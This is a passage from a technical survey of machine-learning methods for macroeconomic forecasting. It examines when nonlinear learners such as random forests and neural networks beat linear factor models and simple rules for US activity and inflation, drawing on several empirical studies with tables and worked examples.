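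They advise forecasters to compress the panel into principal components, then replace the linear forecasting equation with a nonlinear learner and choose its settings by K-fold cross-validation, as long as overfitting is kept in check. This advice is based on average results, but for industrial production one and three months ahead, their most accurate models were penalised linear regressions on principal components. The averages also come from a single 38-year period, so the 25 cases are much less independent than they look.

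Summaries of the evidence nevertheless now usually name nonlinearity as the main source of machine learning's gains. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates trend inflation with a neural network, repeats this claim.

### Which form of the inputs works best

Since the nonlinear data-rich models in that experiment took only factors and the target's lags as inputs, the experiment could not show whether factors were the best thing to give them. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, varied the inputs instead. They forecast ten monthly US targets at six horizons, again from 1980 to 2017, with three linear learners (two relatives of lasso and a linear form of boosting) and two nonlinear ones (random forests and boosted trees). Each learner received 16 different input sets, built from five ingredients:

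- the panel in its usual stationary form, mostly monthly growth rates, with lags
- factors, with lags
- the original levels of the series, such as the unemployment rate itself
- moving averages of each series over the latest month, the latest two months, and so on
- two principal components of each series' own recent history, which summarise its last 12 months in two numbers

The moving averages contain nothing that the lags don't already contain. They matter because a penalty or a tree treats them differently. Take one series with lags $x_1, \dots, x_P$, where $x_1$ is the latest month, and replace the lags with running sums $s_p = x_1 + \dots + x_p$. If the lags have coefficients $\beta_p$, the same forecast in terms of the sums has coefficients

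$$\theta_p = \beta_p - \beta_{p+1} \quad \text{for } p < P, \qquad \theta_P = \beta_P.$$

A ridge penalty on the $\theta$s therefore pulls each lag's coefficient towards that of its neighbour, whereas a penalty on the $\beta$s pulls each one towards zero. Suppose each of the last 12 months matters equally, with a coefficient of 0.1. The penalty is $0.12\lambda$ on the lags and $0.01\lambda$ on the sums. If only the latest month matters, with the same coefficient, the penalty is $0.01\lambda$ either way. If only the sixth month matters, it is $0.01\lambda$ on the lags and $0.02\lambda$ on the sums. Dividing each sum by its length gives a moving average, and the idea is the same. Pulling neighbouring lags together looks like a sensible prior for monthly data, where the average of three months of job growth is usually a better guide than any single month.

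Trees have no explicit penalty, but moving averages help them too, because they save splits.

At least one unconventional input (levels, moving averages or components of a series' own history) appeared in the most accurate model in 47 of the 60 combinations of target and horizon. This headline count alone is not evidence that these inputs improve forecasts. Thirteen of the 16 input sets contain at least one of them, so a set picked at random would include one about 81% of the time, compared with the 78% observed.

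Other counts are stronger evidence. Two of the five learners were tree-based, and they won 38 of those 47 cases. Factors were in nine of the 16 available sets but in the overwhelming majority of winning sets. Moving averages were in only six of the 16, yet they were in the winning set for production, employment, unemployment and income at every horizon from one month to a year. Those 20 cases overlap a good deal, but luck is an unlikely explanation.

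The paper also runs the same kind of fixed-effects regression as before, which avoids choosing the best models after seeing their results. Adding moving averages to a random forest raised R-squared by 16 points for industrial production three months ahead and by 14 points for employment six months ahead. Adding them to the linear methods more often lowered R-squared, except in short-horizon forecasts of inflation and the money stock and in a few cases at longer horizons.

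Using a handful of factors instead of the whole panel improved accuracy significantly, with the largest gains for nonlinear learners at long horizons. This is the clearest support for the advice to compress first, but factors aren't always enough. For industrial production 3 to 12 months ahead, the best input sets contained no factors. When forests forecast it three months ahead, moving averages combined with factors and the panel beat either factors or the panel alone, and the gap arose mainly during and after the 2008 recession. For consumer and producer prices, however, a forest using only factors was the best choice at most horizons.

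Adding squared series and factors based on them, meant to capture volatility, harmed the linear methods and barely helped trees. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues take this as a sign that letting the learner find nonlinearities works better than supplying simple powers of the inputs.

### Forecasting the average or averaging the forecasts

In the same experiment, a choice that forecasters rarely think about had a large effect. To forecast average growth over the next 12 months, they can fit one model to that average, or fit 12 models, one for growth in each future month, and average the forecasts. Least squares gives the same answer either way. Ridge regression does so only if all 12 models use the same penalty, and with lasso or trees the answers generally differ.

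Separate monthly models should work better when different predictors matter in each month, and a single model for the average should work better when the same predictor matters in both. Suppose growth next month depends on predictor A and growth the month after on predictor B, each with coefficient $\beta$ and independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each monthly model has to include only one predictor, and the ratio of its coefficient to the noise is $\beta/\sigma$. A model for the two-month average has to include both predictors. Each has coefficient $\beta/2$ and the noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, so the ratio is 29% lower. If A drives growth in both months, its coefficient for the average is still $\beta$ and the noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, so the ratio is 41% higher than in the monthly models.

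The data showed both patterns. For production, employment, unemployment, income and consumption, averaging separate forecasts was more accurate, sometimes by around 30 points of R-squared, and the inputs the forests relied on changed from one future month to the next. For the money stock and the two price indexes, the single model was more accurate at 6 to 12 months. For these three, the forests relied on much the same inputs across those months, mainly the target's own persistence.

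Part of the gain for real activity came from the slow recoveries after the last three recessions in the sample. The single model's forecasts stayed close to the long-run average, while the separate models put more weight on recent growth and caught up sooner. Thirty points is more than the largest gain from nonlinearity in the earlier experiment, so researchers can mistake the effect of the choice of target for an effect of the learner.

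### Neural networks on the raw panel

Chi and colleagues used a different kind of test and reached a much less favorable conclusion about nonlinearity. They forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead, using 130 monthly series as inputs without computing factors. Their models are neural networks with zero, one or two hidden layers of two, four or eight units each, with a ridge penalty on all the weights. A network with one layer of eight units has 1,057 parameters, and they trained the first models on 240 months of data.

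The test targets the whole distribution of outcomes. Each model forecasts a quantile, for example the level that the change in unemployment should stay below 95% of the time. The score is the pinball loss, which for quantile $\tau$, outcome $y$ and forecast $q$ is

$$L_\tau = \tau\max(y-q,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,0).$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, an outcome 0.2 points above the forecast gives a loss of 0.19, and one 0.2 points below it gives a loss of 0.01. The 95th percentile minimises the average loss. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

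A grid of layers, units, activation functions and penalties is hard to summarise, so Chi and colleagues reduce it to one number, a complexity index. They estimate each network on the data up to January 1980 and divide the variance of its fitted forecasts over those months by the variance for the network without any penalty. The index is 0 when the forecast is constant at the historical quantile, and 1 when there is no penalty, which with this many inputs means a nearly perfect fit to the past. For each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they find the combination of network and penalty that comes closest to it. Very different networks can have the same index, and the approach assumes that such networks forecast about equally well. Chi and colleagues checked this against the full grid and found it a reasonable approximation.

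They chose the model using a validation period, 1980–1999, and judged it on a test period, 2000–2024. To isolate the effect of nonlinearity, they repeated the experiments with linear activation functions, which limit the network to linear relationships. The table shows the change in test-period loss relative to the constant forecast, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Complexity index | Median, full network | Median, linear | 95th percentile, full network | 95th percentile, linear |
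|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.7% | −4.3% | −17.4% | −26.8% |
| 0.2 | −5.8% | −7.0% | −28.7% | −28.2% |
| 0.3 | −3.5% | −5.6% | −28.4% | −29.5% |
| 0.5 | +2.9% | +2.3% | −20.5% | −24.2% |
| 0.7 | +12.0% | +8.4% | +5.3% | −2.8% |
| 1.0 | +50.3% | +13.2% | +29.9% | +28.3% |

The panel helped forecast the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. With moderate complexity, the loss at the 95th percentile fell by up to 29%, which is 2.2 standard errors from zero. The best reduction at the median was about 6%, only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Without a penalty, the forecasts at both the median and the 95th percentile were much worse than the constant forecast.

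The linear version did as well as the full network almost everywhere. At the median it was slightly better at every complexity in the table except 0.1. The difference was largest with no penalty, where the linear version lost 13% and the full network 50%. Even with a penalty, nonlinearity brought no visible gain here.

A forecaster could also have picked out the 29% only in hindsight. In the validation period, the best index for the full network at the 95th percentile was 0.1, just ahead of 0.2. A forecaster who chose 0.1 on that basis would have gained 17% in the test period. For the linear version, the validation data also narrowly favoured 0.2, and the test gain was 28%. Choices this close could easily have gone the other way, so I wouldn't read the gap between 17% and 28% as proof that linear models are better, but it isn't evidence for the nonlinear ones either.

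### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies differ little at the one-month horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' estimates imply that nonlinearity adds about one point of R-squared on average at one and three months. Chi and colleagues, who looked at one month, found roughly no gain.

The disagreement is about longer horizons. Chi and colleagues also forecast the change in unemployment over a year and report that the networks and the linear version gave nearly identical predictions. They found the same for industrial production one month ahead. They show both results as charts without loss figures, so the charts could hide a modest difference in accuracy. But a gain of 13 points of R-squared should probably be visible, so the horizon is not the whole explanation.

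The inputs are a better candidate explanation. De Mol and colleagues showed that a ridge penalty on the raw panel gives nearly the same forecast as a few factors, so the linear model gets the benefit of factors without computing them. By contrast, a nonlinear network on the raw panel has to learn from a few hundred months both which combinations of the 130 series matter and the nonlinear relationship between them and the target. In Fan and Gu's simulations, networks on the raw panel did badly at every panel size, while networks on factors did well. The transformations experiment also supports this explanation, since replacing the panel with factors helped trees more than it helped linear methods. Chi and colleagues therefore compared a linear model in favourable conditions with a nonlinear one in unfavourable conditions. Their result is good evidence against feeding a large panel straight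 into a small network, but weaker evidence against nonlinear functions of factors.

Their inputs also appear to be the current values of the 130 series without further lags. In the other experiment, kernel ridge regression on only the target's own lags improved on the linear autoregression for all five targets. A network without those lags could not have found that kind of pattern.

The learners differ too, but this probably matters less. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left neural networks out of their main experiment because re-tuning them at every stage was impractical. When they added networks as a check, their conclusions did not change. Those networks also had factors as inputs.

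A more serious question is whether the linear models were regularised as well as the nonlinear ones. Chi and colleagues tuned both models with the same grid of penalties and the same validation period, and compared them at equal complexity, so any remaining gain would have had to come from the shape of the relationship. The fixed-effects regression compares group averages, so some of the gain credited to nonlinearity could come from better regularisation. A random forest's random choice of inputs, for instance, shrinks the influence of every input much as ridge regression does. But regularisation can't explain the whole gain, because kernel ridge regression and linear ridge regression have the same type of penalty, and in the data-rich case the kernel gained about as much as the forest.

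The difference in tuning schedules has the opposite effect. Chi and colleagues chose their settings using 1980–1999 data and kept them for the next 25 years, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose theirs again every two years. If the best degree of flexibility changes over time, fixed settings make a flexible method look worse than it would with regular retuning.

The test periods also differ in that only one includes April 2020, when the pandemic pushed the unemployment rate up by more than ten percentage points. Under squared error, a miss of 10 points counts as much as about 4,400 misses of 0.15 points, and the test period has only 300 months. Under absolute error, it counts as much as 67. Chi and colleagues found that a linear model fitted by least squares gave erratic forecasts after the outbreak, while their quantile forecasts stayed plausible. The pinball loss was the right choice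 for their sample, but it also gives less weight to improvements that occur only in the worst months. If nonlinear models are most useful in turbulent periods, this lowers their measured value. The choice of loss can't explain much of the gap, however, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found the same pattern of gains with absolute errors, and found that nonlinearity also improved density forecasts.

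### Adding a nonlinear part to a linear model

A third design avoids the choice between a linear and a nonlinear model by adding the two together. Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, start with a vector autoregression for 22 quarterly US series and add a small number of nonlinear functions that all the series share:

$$y_t = A x_t + \Lambda\,\mu(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

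Here $x_t$ contains the last two quarters of every series. The matrix $A$ is the ordinary linear part. Each function in $\mu$ is a sum of 250 small regression trees, and $\Lambda$ determines how strongly each series responds to each function. A prior shrinks the entries of $\Lambda$ towards zero, so the model becomes linear when the data show no sign of nonlinearity. In simulations, its forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as a linear model's when the true relationships were linear, and clearly more accurate when they were nonlinear.

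Sharing the functions helps with the shortage of data that also hurts large networks. Output, consumption and industrial production probably respond to tighter credit in similar nonlinear ways, and estimating one curve from all of them is easier than estimating one for each. Eight shared functions did only slightly better than one, and the prior shrank the last three or four of the eight almost to zero.

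Clark and colleagues tested the model on 2002–2023. They evaluated the full predictive distribution for all 22 series with the energy score, which rewards distributions concentrated close to the outcome. The table gives the ratio of the model's score to that of the same model without the nonlinear part, so values below 1 mean that the nonlinear part improved the forecasts.

| Horizon | 2002–2023 | 2002–2007 | 2008–2019 | 2020–2023 |
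|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 4 quarters | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 8 quarters | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 12 quarters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

These figures are for the version with eight functions. Over the full period, nonlinearity improved the score by 1% one quarter ahead and by 11% to 12% at one to three years. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found the same dependence on the horizon with a different model, frequency and score. The gains were largest in 2008–2019 and did not come from the pandemic. After 2020, the nonlinear model was worse one quarter ahead.

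The nonlinear part was nonetheless small for GDP, unemployment and the policy rate, with a standard deviation less than a tenth of the linear part's. For consumer prices, the ratio was over 40%. For output and employment, the nonlinear part stayed near zero in normal times and became relevant around recessions, especially in 2008–2009 and 2020. This helps reconcile the two conclusions, because a correction that is nearly always close to zero adds little to the average one-month forecast but can still matter when the forecast period includes a recession.

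These gains are in density forecasts, however, and the linear benchmark assumes that the size of the shocks never changes, which fits the years around 2008 and 2020 badly. A linear model that allows larger shocks in a crisis might capture part of the 11%, since some of what looks like a curved relationship may be a change in volatility.

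## Why gains can be similar across variables

When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave their models the large panel, replacing a linear model with a nonlinear one improved forecasts of industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates, five targets that behave quite differently. Random forests and kernel ridge regression also work differently, but they usually produced similar gains. The researchers repeated the exercise with boosted trees and neural networks, and described the data-rich improvements as "very homogeneous".

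Nonlinear methods can improve forecasts of different variables, such as unemployment and housing starts, by similar amounts. The nonlinear pattern is then probably common to the whole economy. Different methods, such as random forests and kernel methods, can also improve forecasts of the same variable by similar amounts, probably because the data contain a pattern that any flexible method can find.

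How similar the gains look depends on whether they are measured in R-squared or RMSFE. A gain of 9 points of R-squared lowers the RMSFE by 16% for a target that starts at a linear R-squared of 0.70, but by only 5% for one that starts at 0.10.

### Gains by target and by learner

The table shows the twelve-month-ahead RMSFEs that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report, relative to an autoregression. The linear factor model uses the BIC to choose its settings, and the nonlinear models use K-fold cross-validation.

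| Target | Linear, factors | Forest, factors | Kernel, factors | Forest, own lags | Kernel, own lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Yield gap | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Housing starts | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

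Compared with the linear factor model, the kernel method lowered the RMSFE by 9% to 13%, a narrow range, for four targets, but raised it by 9% for inflation. The forest lowered the RMSFE for all five targets, but the reduction ranged from 2% for the yield gap to 13% for housing starts.

Without the panel, the learners differed more. Averaged over all horizons, the kernel method improved forecasts of every target, while forests improved only those of industrial production and inflation and worsened the other three. The twelve-month results in the table show the same pattern. These data-poor gains are also less secure, because they did not hold up under absolute instead of squared error.

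With the panel, the two learners differed significantly only for inflation. Adding factors improved the forest's ratio from 0.96 to 0.87 but worsened the kernel's from 0.83 to 0.98. A likely reason is that factors that matter little for inflation blur the kernel's comparison of inflation's own recent path, whereas a forest can avoid splitting on them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did not test this explanation and concluded only that the type of nonlinearity seems to matter for inflation.

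The extra learners produced similar results. The boosted trees used eight factors, and the neural networks used twelve, with one or two hidden layers whose sizes the team fixed in advance. Both gained most at horizons of 9 to 24 months, and their results were again more scattered when they used only the target's own lags. But inflation and housing starts benefited most from these two methods, while the measures of real activity gained less than they had with forests and kernels. How evenly the gains spread across targets therefore depends partly on the learner.

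### A shared summary of the economy

In a data-rich model, every target gets the same factors as inputs. Suppose that each target $v$ depends on them as follows:

$$y_{v,t+h} = a_v + b_v'F_t + c_v\,\phi(F_t) + e_{v,t+h}$$

The function $\phi$ is nonlinear and the same for every target. It might stay near zero in most months and become large when activity is weak and credit is tight. The coefficient $c_v$ measures how strongly target $v$ responds, and its sign can differ across targets, since unemployment rises when production falls. Any learner that can approximate $\phi$ will improve the forecast of every target with a sizeable $c_v$. A forest might approximate it with two splits and a kernel method with a smooth curve, but both would learn roughly the same function.

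A forecaster who has only the target's own lags must infer the state of the economy from one series, and some series are more informative than others. Suppose $\phi$ accounts for 10 points of R-squared in each of two targets, beyond what a linear model captures. If the panel explains 90% of the variation in $\phi$, both targets gain 9 points, ignoring estimation error. If the first target's own lags also explain 90% but the second's explain only 30%, the gains without the panel are 9 points and 3 points.

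The panel makes the gains equal in this example only because both targets respond equally strongly to $\phi$. If $\phi$ accounted for 2 points in the second target instead of 10, the panel would give gains of 9 and 1.8. A shared set of factors gives the learner the same information for every target, but the targets can differ in how strongly they respond to it.

This account is an interpretation, since Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did not estimate a common $\phi$. The closest direct evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who found that one shared nonlinear function did almost as well as eight, although the strength of the response varied widely between series in their model.

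Some nonlinearities are specific to particular series. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) gives three recent examples of nonlinearity: the global financial crisis, the pandemic, and central banks reaching the lower limit on interest rates. The first two affected nearly every series, but the lower limit directly constrains only the policy rate and other short rates. Once the policy rate is near zero, a further fall in the activity factor can still reduce employment but can barely lower the policy rate. The paper notes that few factor models allow such nonlinear links between the factors and the observed series.

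Gains can also be similar because they are all close to zero. *LGB+* (2026) describes the dominance of simple linear dynamics, especially a variable's own past at short horizons, as a long-standing regularity in macroeconomic forecasting. That fits the small average gains from nonlinearity at one and three months, which do not require a common mechanism.

### When nonlinearity helps most

If a common function drives the gains, they should be larger in economic states where that function matters. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested this by letting the gain from nonlinearity depend on economic conditions in the month when they made the forecast. They measured uncertainty with an index of how hard many economic series are to predict, and financial stress with an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The table shows how many points of R-squared a one-standard-deviation rise in each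 condition added to the gain, for horizons of 9 to 24 months.

| Condition | All models | Data-rich models | All models, last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | +18.0 | +34.9 | +9.7 |
| Tighter financial conditions | +7.2 | +6.8 | +20.3 |
| House-price growth | −9.7 | −11.6 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Consumer expectations | +4.7 | +10.3 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| One-year Treasury rate | −14.2 | −17.3 | +2.1 (not significant) |
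| Unemployment rate | +0.8 (not significant) | +5.7 | +8.5 |

Uncertainty had the largest effect in the data-rich models. Their gain was 13.5 points under average conditions and about 48 points when uncertainty was one standard deviation above average. The regression implies a loss of 21 points when uncertainty was one standard deviation below average, and no gain or loss at about 0.4 standard deviations below. These figures are extrapolations from a straight line that holds every other condition at its average, but uncertainty and financial stress tend to rise together.

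Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that machine learning mostly captures nonlinearities linked to uncertainty and financial frictions, which make borrowing harder when lenders are cautious. A fall in sales has a larger effect on the economy when firms can't borrow to absorb it and have to cut jobs and investment instead. This mechanism would affect many target variables in the same months.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the coefficients suggests, partly because months with large errors dominate the measure. Suppose a nonlinear model always cuts the squared error by 15%. The gain is 6 points in a calm month, when the linear model's squared error is 0.4 times the variance, and 30 points in a turbulent month, when it is 2 times the variance. Gains would therefore rise with uncertainty even if nonlinearity were equally useful in every month. This effect can't explain why the implied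 gain turns negative in calm periods, but it could explain much of the slope.

Because the regression also pools all five targets, it shows that the average gain rises with uncertainty, but not that each target's gain does. A stronger test of the common-state explanation would estimate the effect of uncertainty separately for each target and check whether the effects were similar.

The evidence on housing busts is particularly fragile. Over the full period, gains from nonlinearity were larger when house prices were falling, but this effect almost vanished in the last 20 years, even though they include the largest US housing bust of the sample. Financial conditions had their strongest effect in those years. House prices fell and credit tightened together around 2008, so the estimated effect of financial conditions may include some of the effect of falling house prices. The effect of low interest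 rates also disappeared in the last 20 years. Rates trended down through most of the sample, so the full-period estimate may only reflect gains that grew over time.

Two other studies found larger gains for bad outcomes or in bad times, but neither shows that nonlinearity caused them. In the test by Chi and colleagues, a linear model matched the neural network, and the panel of predictors helped most in forecasting the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. The best improvement for the 5th percentile, which describes the chance of a sharp fall in unemployment, was less than 8%.

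Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, pretrained a small model on simulated series, adapted it to economic data and tracked its forecast errors. The model's lead over an autoregression was largest around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 crisis, when it forecast payrolls, unemployment and the federal funds rate much better. In calm expansions the autoregression was hard to beat. The federal funds rate departed from this common pattern in 2022–2023, when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily and the autoregression forecast the rate much better than the model did.

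### Where the similarity breaks down

Averaging over horizons can hide large differences between learners. For the yield gap one month ahead, kernel ridge regression on factors had a relative RMSFE of 1.38, compared with 1.01 for the forest. At twelve months the kernel did better, at 0.83 compared with 0.91. A test that finds no significant difference between their averages therefore does not show that the two methods are interchangeable.

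The five targets also share a history. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plotted errors in twelve-month forecasts over three-year windows. For every target except the yield gap, the errors had similar peaks around the recessions of 1981 and 2008 and were smaller in the calm years between. Similar gains for several targets may therefore come from the same few episodes. If the errors in the five estimated gains had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average gain would be only as precise as an average over about 1.7 independent targets.

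Recessions do not fully explain the gains, however, because nonlinearity also helped in expansions, and helped more than it did in recessions. This makes it less likely that a couple of slumps created the result. It also makes it harder to argue that $\phi$ matters mainly in a crisis, unless financial stress and uncertainty often rise before a recession begins.

The value of the panel also differed between targets and over time. In the last 20 years of the test, it made forecasts of housing starts worse. The linear factor models for housing starts also used fewer predictors in that period, while those for industrial production and unemployment used more. Housing may have begun to follow forces that the leading factors do not capture, such as mortgage lending standards. The full-period results still favour nonlinear models with factors for housing starts at nearly all horizons, so the panel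 can be useful to a random forest even when it is a poor input for a linear equation.

In quarterly US data, nonlinearity significantly improved forecasts of investment, disposable income and consumer prices, but not of GDP or consumption. GDP and investment rise and fall together, so a shared state of the economy cannot by itself explain the difference. The forecast horizon explains part of it. For GDP one quarter ahead, the linear factor model had an RMSFE of 0.88 relative to the autoregression, and the forest had 0.94. Eight quarters ahead, the linear model only matched the autoregression, at 1.00, while the forest reached 0.86. The average gain from nonlinearity across horizons can therefore be near zero even when the gain at long horizons is substantial.

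Canadian data provide a partial test of the role of financial stress. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied the same methods to 139 Canadian series and forecast the same five variables from 2000 to 2017. The gains from nonlinearity were smaller than in the United States and, on average, not significant for real activity. They suggest the reason is Canada's more concentrated and strictly regulated banking system, which avoided a crisis and a housing bust. In the United States, the gains over roughly the same years were larger than in the full sample, so the choice of period does not explain the difference between the countries.

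The Canadian results fit the idea that gains depend on stress, but not that they are uniform across variables. Nonlinearity was still very useful for forecasting inflation and housing starts, even though a country without a housing bust should have gained least on housing. The test also covers only one Canadian recession, and the team proposed its explanation after seeing the results.

### Payrolls and the federal funds rate

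Forecasts from a linear factor model show most clearly that the same inputs need not bring similar gains. Carriero and colleagues made diffusion-index forecasts of 123 FRED-MD series, using up to eight factors. They used the data as they stood at each forecast date from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. One month ahead, the mean squared error was 24% lower than that of a first-order autoregression for payroll employment but about 2.5 times as high for the federal funds rate (RMSFE ratios of 0.873 and 1.576).

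The contrast shrank at longer horizons. At six months the ratios were 0.935 for payrolls and 1.040 for the federal funds rate, and at twelve months they were 1.022 and 1.038. Other series showed a similar but smaller contrast one month ahead, when the median ratio was 0.945 for labor-market series, 0.936 for housing and 1.059 for interest and exchange rates.

Carriero and colleagues attribute the weak interest-rate forecasts partly to transforming the data so that the models forecast the monthly change in the rate instead of its level. The history of the federal funds rate probably made this worse. The rate barely moved from 2009 to 2015, so a forecast of almost no change was nearly always right. The factor model estimated its coefficients on all earlier data, including years when the Federal Reserve moved rates sharply in response to the economy, so it would have kept predicting changes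 that the lower limit on rates ruled out. Payrolls had no such limit, and hiring usually responds to broad economic conditions over several months.

Across all 123 series, the factor model's median ratio one month ahead was 0.979. That figure alone suggests a small gain for most variables, but the model forecast payrolls well and the federal funds rate very badly.

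## US inflation as a repeated test

Simple rules have long been hard to beat at forecasting US inflation. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested forecasts based on the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation rises when unemployment is low. Their benchmark was a random walk, which predicts that inflation over the next twelve months will equal inflation over the past twelve. In many cases the Phillips curve forecasts were no more accurate.

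Stock and Watson proposed another simple rule in 2007. It splits monthly inflation $\pi_t$ into a trend $\tau_t$ and noise:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + e^{h_t/2}\varepsilon_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The trend moves by random steps $u_t$, and $h_t$ lets the size of the noise change over time. The forecast for every future month is the latest estimate of the trend. If the size of the noise is constant, this estimate is an average of past inflation, with smaller weights on older months. When the variance of the trend's steps is 4% of the noise variance, the weights on the latest three months are 18%, 15% and 12%, most recent first. When the two variances are equal, the weights are 62%, 24% and 9%.

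Both rules follow the recent level of inflation and have almost no parameters to estimate. A regression fitted to several decades of data instead pulls its forecasts towards an average that may be out of date. The ARMA model that performed best for changes in inflation in the comparison by Leroux and colleagues has the same advantage as the simple rules.

### A random forest with 508 predictors

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, reported that machine learning with a large panel consistently beat these rules. In their 2019 working paper of the same title, they took the 122 FRED-MD series without gaps from January 1960 to December 2015 and added four principal components. Four lags of each of these, plus four lags of inflation, make 508 predictors. They forecast consumer price inflation in each of the next twelve months, with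 a separate model for each month, and added up the monthly forecasts to get totals for the next three, six and twelve months.

The test covered the 312 months from 1990 to 2015. The team estimated every model on a moving window, about 30 years long for forecasts up to 2000 and 41 years long after that. The random forest had 500 trees, each choosing from a third of the predictors at every split. The other models included several versions of lasso, ridge regression, a Bayesian vector autoregression, three kinds of factor model and several methods that average many regressions.

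The table gives RMSFEs relative to a random walk. The last column averages the results for the twelve single months and the three totals.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over next 12 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| Stock and Watson's trend model | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Four factors, linear | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
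| Adaptive lasso | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Linear regressions on the forest's variables | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Forest on the adaptive lasso's variables | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The random walk is a weak benchmark for single months because it predicts that the latest monthly figure, including its noise, will repeat. If inflation in the latest month and the target month is uncorrelated, the random walk's squared error is on average twice the variance of inflation. Always predicting the true mean would give an average squared error equal to the variance, and so an RMSFE of 0.71 relative to the random walk, without any predictors. Most of the forest's 32% gain over the random walk twelve months ahead may therefore come from the choice of benchmark.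 Its gain over the autoregression at that horizon is 9%.

Forecasting cumulative inflation over the next twelve months is a harder test, because the random walk is then the same as Atkeson and Ohanian's rule. The autoregression and the factor model were both less accurate than this rule. The random forest's RMSFE was 23% lower than the random walk's and 15% lower than the trend model's.

The autoregression probably did so badly because it was estimated on old data from a period of higher inflation. Consumer prices rose by almost 5% a year in the first estimation window but by only about 2.4% a year in the test period. Forecasts that drift towards the older average miss in the same direction every month, and these errors add up over a year. A forest can avoid some of this by averaging the outcomes of past months that resemble the present, including those in the calm early 1960s.

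The forest's gains over the random walk, the autoregression and the trend model were significant at the 10% level at every horizon. They were also fairly steady over time, as the forest had the lowest RMSFE of the four models in 63% to 100% of rolling four-year periods, depending on the horizon. Its lead was clearest from 2001 to 2015, when inflation was more volatile. In the 1990s, linear methods with shrinkage were slightly better at short horizons.

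The results were weaker for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The forest was still the best method at longer single-month horizons, but the random walk and the trend model were among the best for the totals, so the forest's most convincing gain over simple rules did not carry over.

### Variable selection or nonlinearity

A forest can beat a linear model by choosing better variables or by fitting curves and interactions. Medeiros and colleagues built two hybrids to separate these explanations. The first grows a small tree on each of many resampled datasets, fits a least-squares regression on the variables the tree used, and averages the forecasts. This keeps the forest's way of choosing variables but drops its nonlinearity. The second selects variables with the adaptive lasso, which penalises weakly supported variables more heavily than ordinary lasso does, and fits a forest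 using only those.

One month ahead, the linear hybrid was the most accurate method, so nonlinearity brought no benefit. But for the twelve-month total, the adaptive lasso had a ratio of 0.96, a forest on its selected variables had 0.80, and a forest on all 508 predictors had 0.77. Replacing the linear model with a forest cut the error by 17%. Restoring the discarded predictors cut it by only another 4%, so the forest did nearly as well with far fewer inputs.

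Medeiros and colleagues conclude that selection and nonlinearity both matter, since the full forest was the best method at 11 of the 15 horizons. But the 17% probably overstates the role of nonlinearity, because a forest also gains from averaging its trees. Bagging, which averages linear regressions fitted to 100 resampled datasets, had a ratio of 0.82 for the twelve-month total, much closer to the forest's ratio than those of the other linear methods.

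Ridge regression was also close for single months. Medeiros and colleagues used a procedure that eliminates models until the rest are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. With squared errors and a strict 50% confidence level, ridge remained at 14 of the 15 horizons.

Boosted trees beat the forest for the twelve-month total, at 0.71. A linear model with squares and products of the predictors, estimated by the adaptive lasso, tied with the forest at five horizons, which suggests that the forest's advantage comes partly from interactions between predictors. A neural network with three hidden layers was generally the worst of the nonlinear methods, and its one-month-ahead forecasts were only as accurate as the random walk's.

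The experiment did not include a forest that used only inflation's own lags, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the panel. In Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' twelve-month inflation forecasts, a kernel method that used inflation's own lags beat a forest that used factors.

The poor results for factors also need careful interpretation. Medeiros and colleagues attribute them to too much aggregation, because ridge, the adaptive lasso and the forest all gave the factors little weight. They measured importance in the forest by shuffling one variable at a time and recording how much accuracy fell. When hundreds of series carry similar information, shuffling a factor reduces accuracy only slightly because the trees can rely on the other series. The factors and their lags were also only 16 of the 508 predictors. In the experiment on data transformations, a forest that used only factors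 was the best choice for consumer prices at most horizons.

### New samples and other countries

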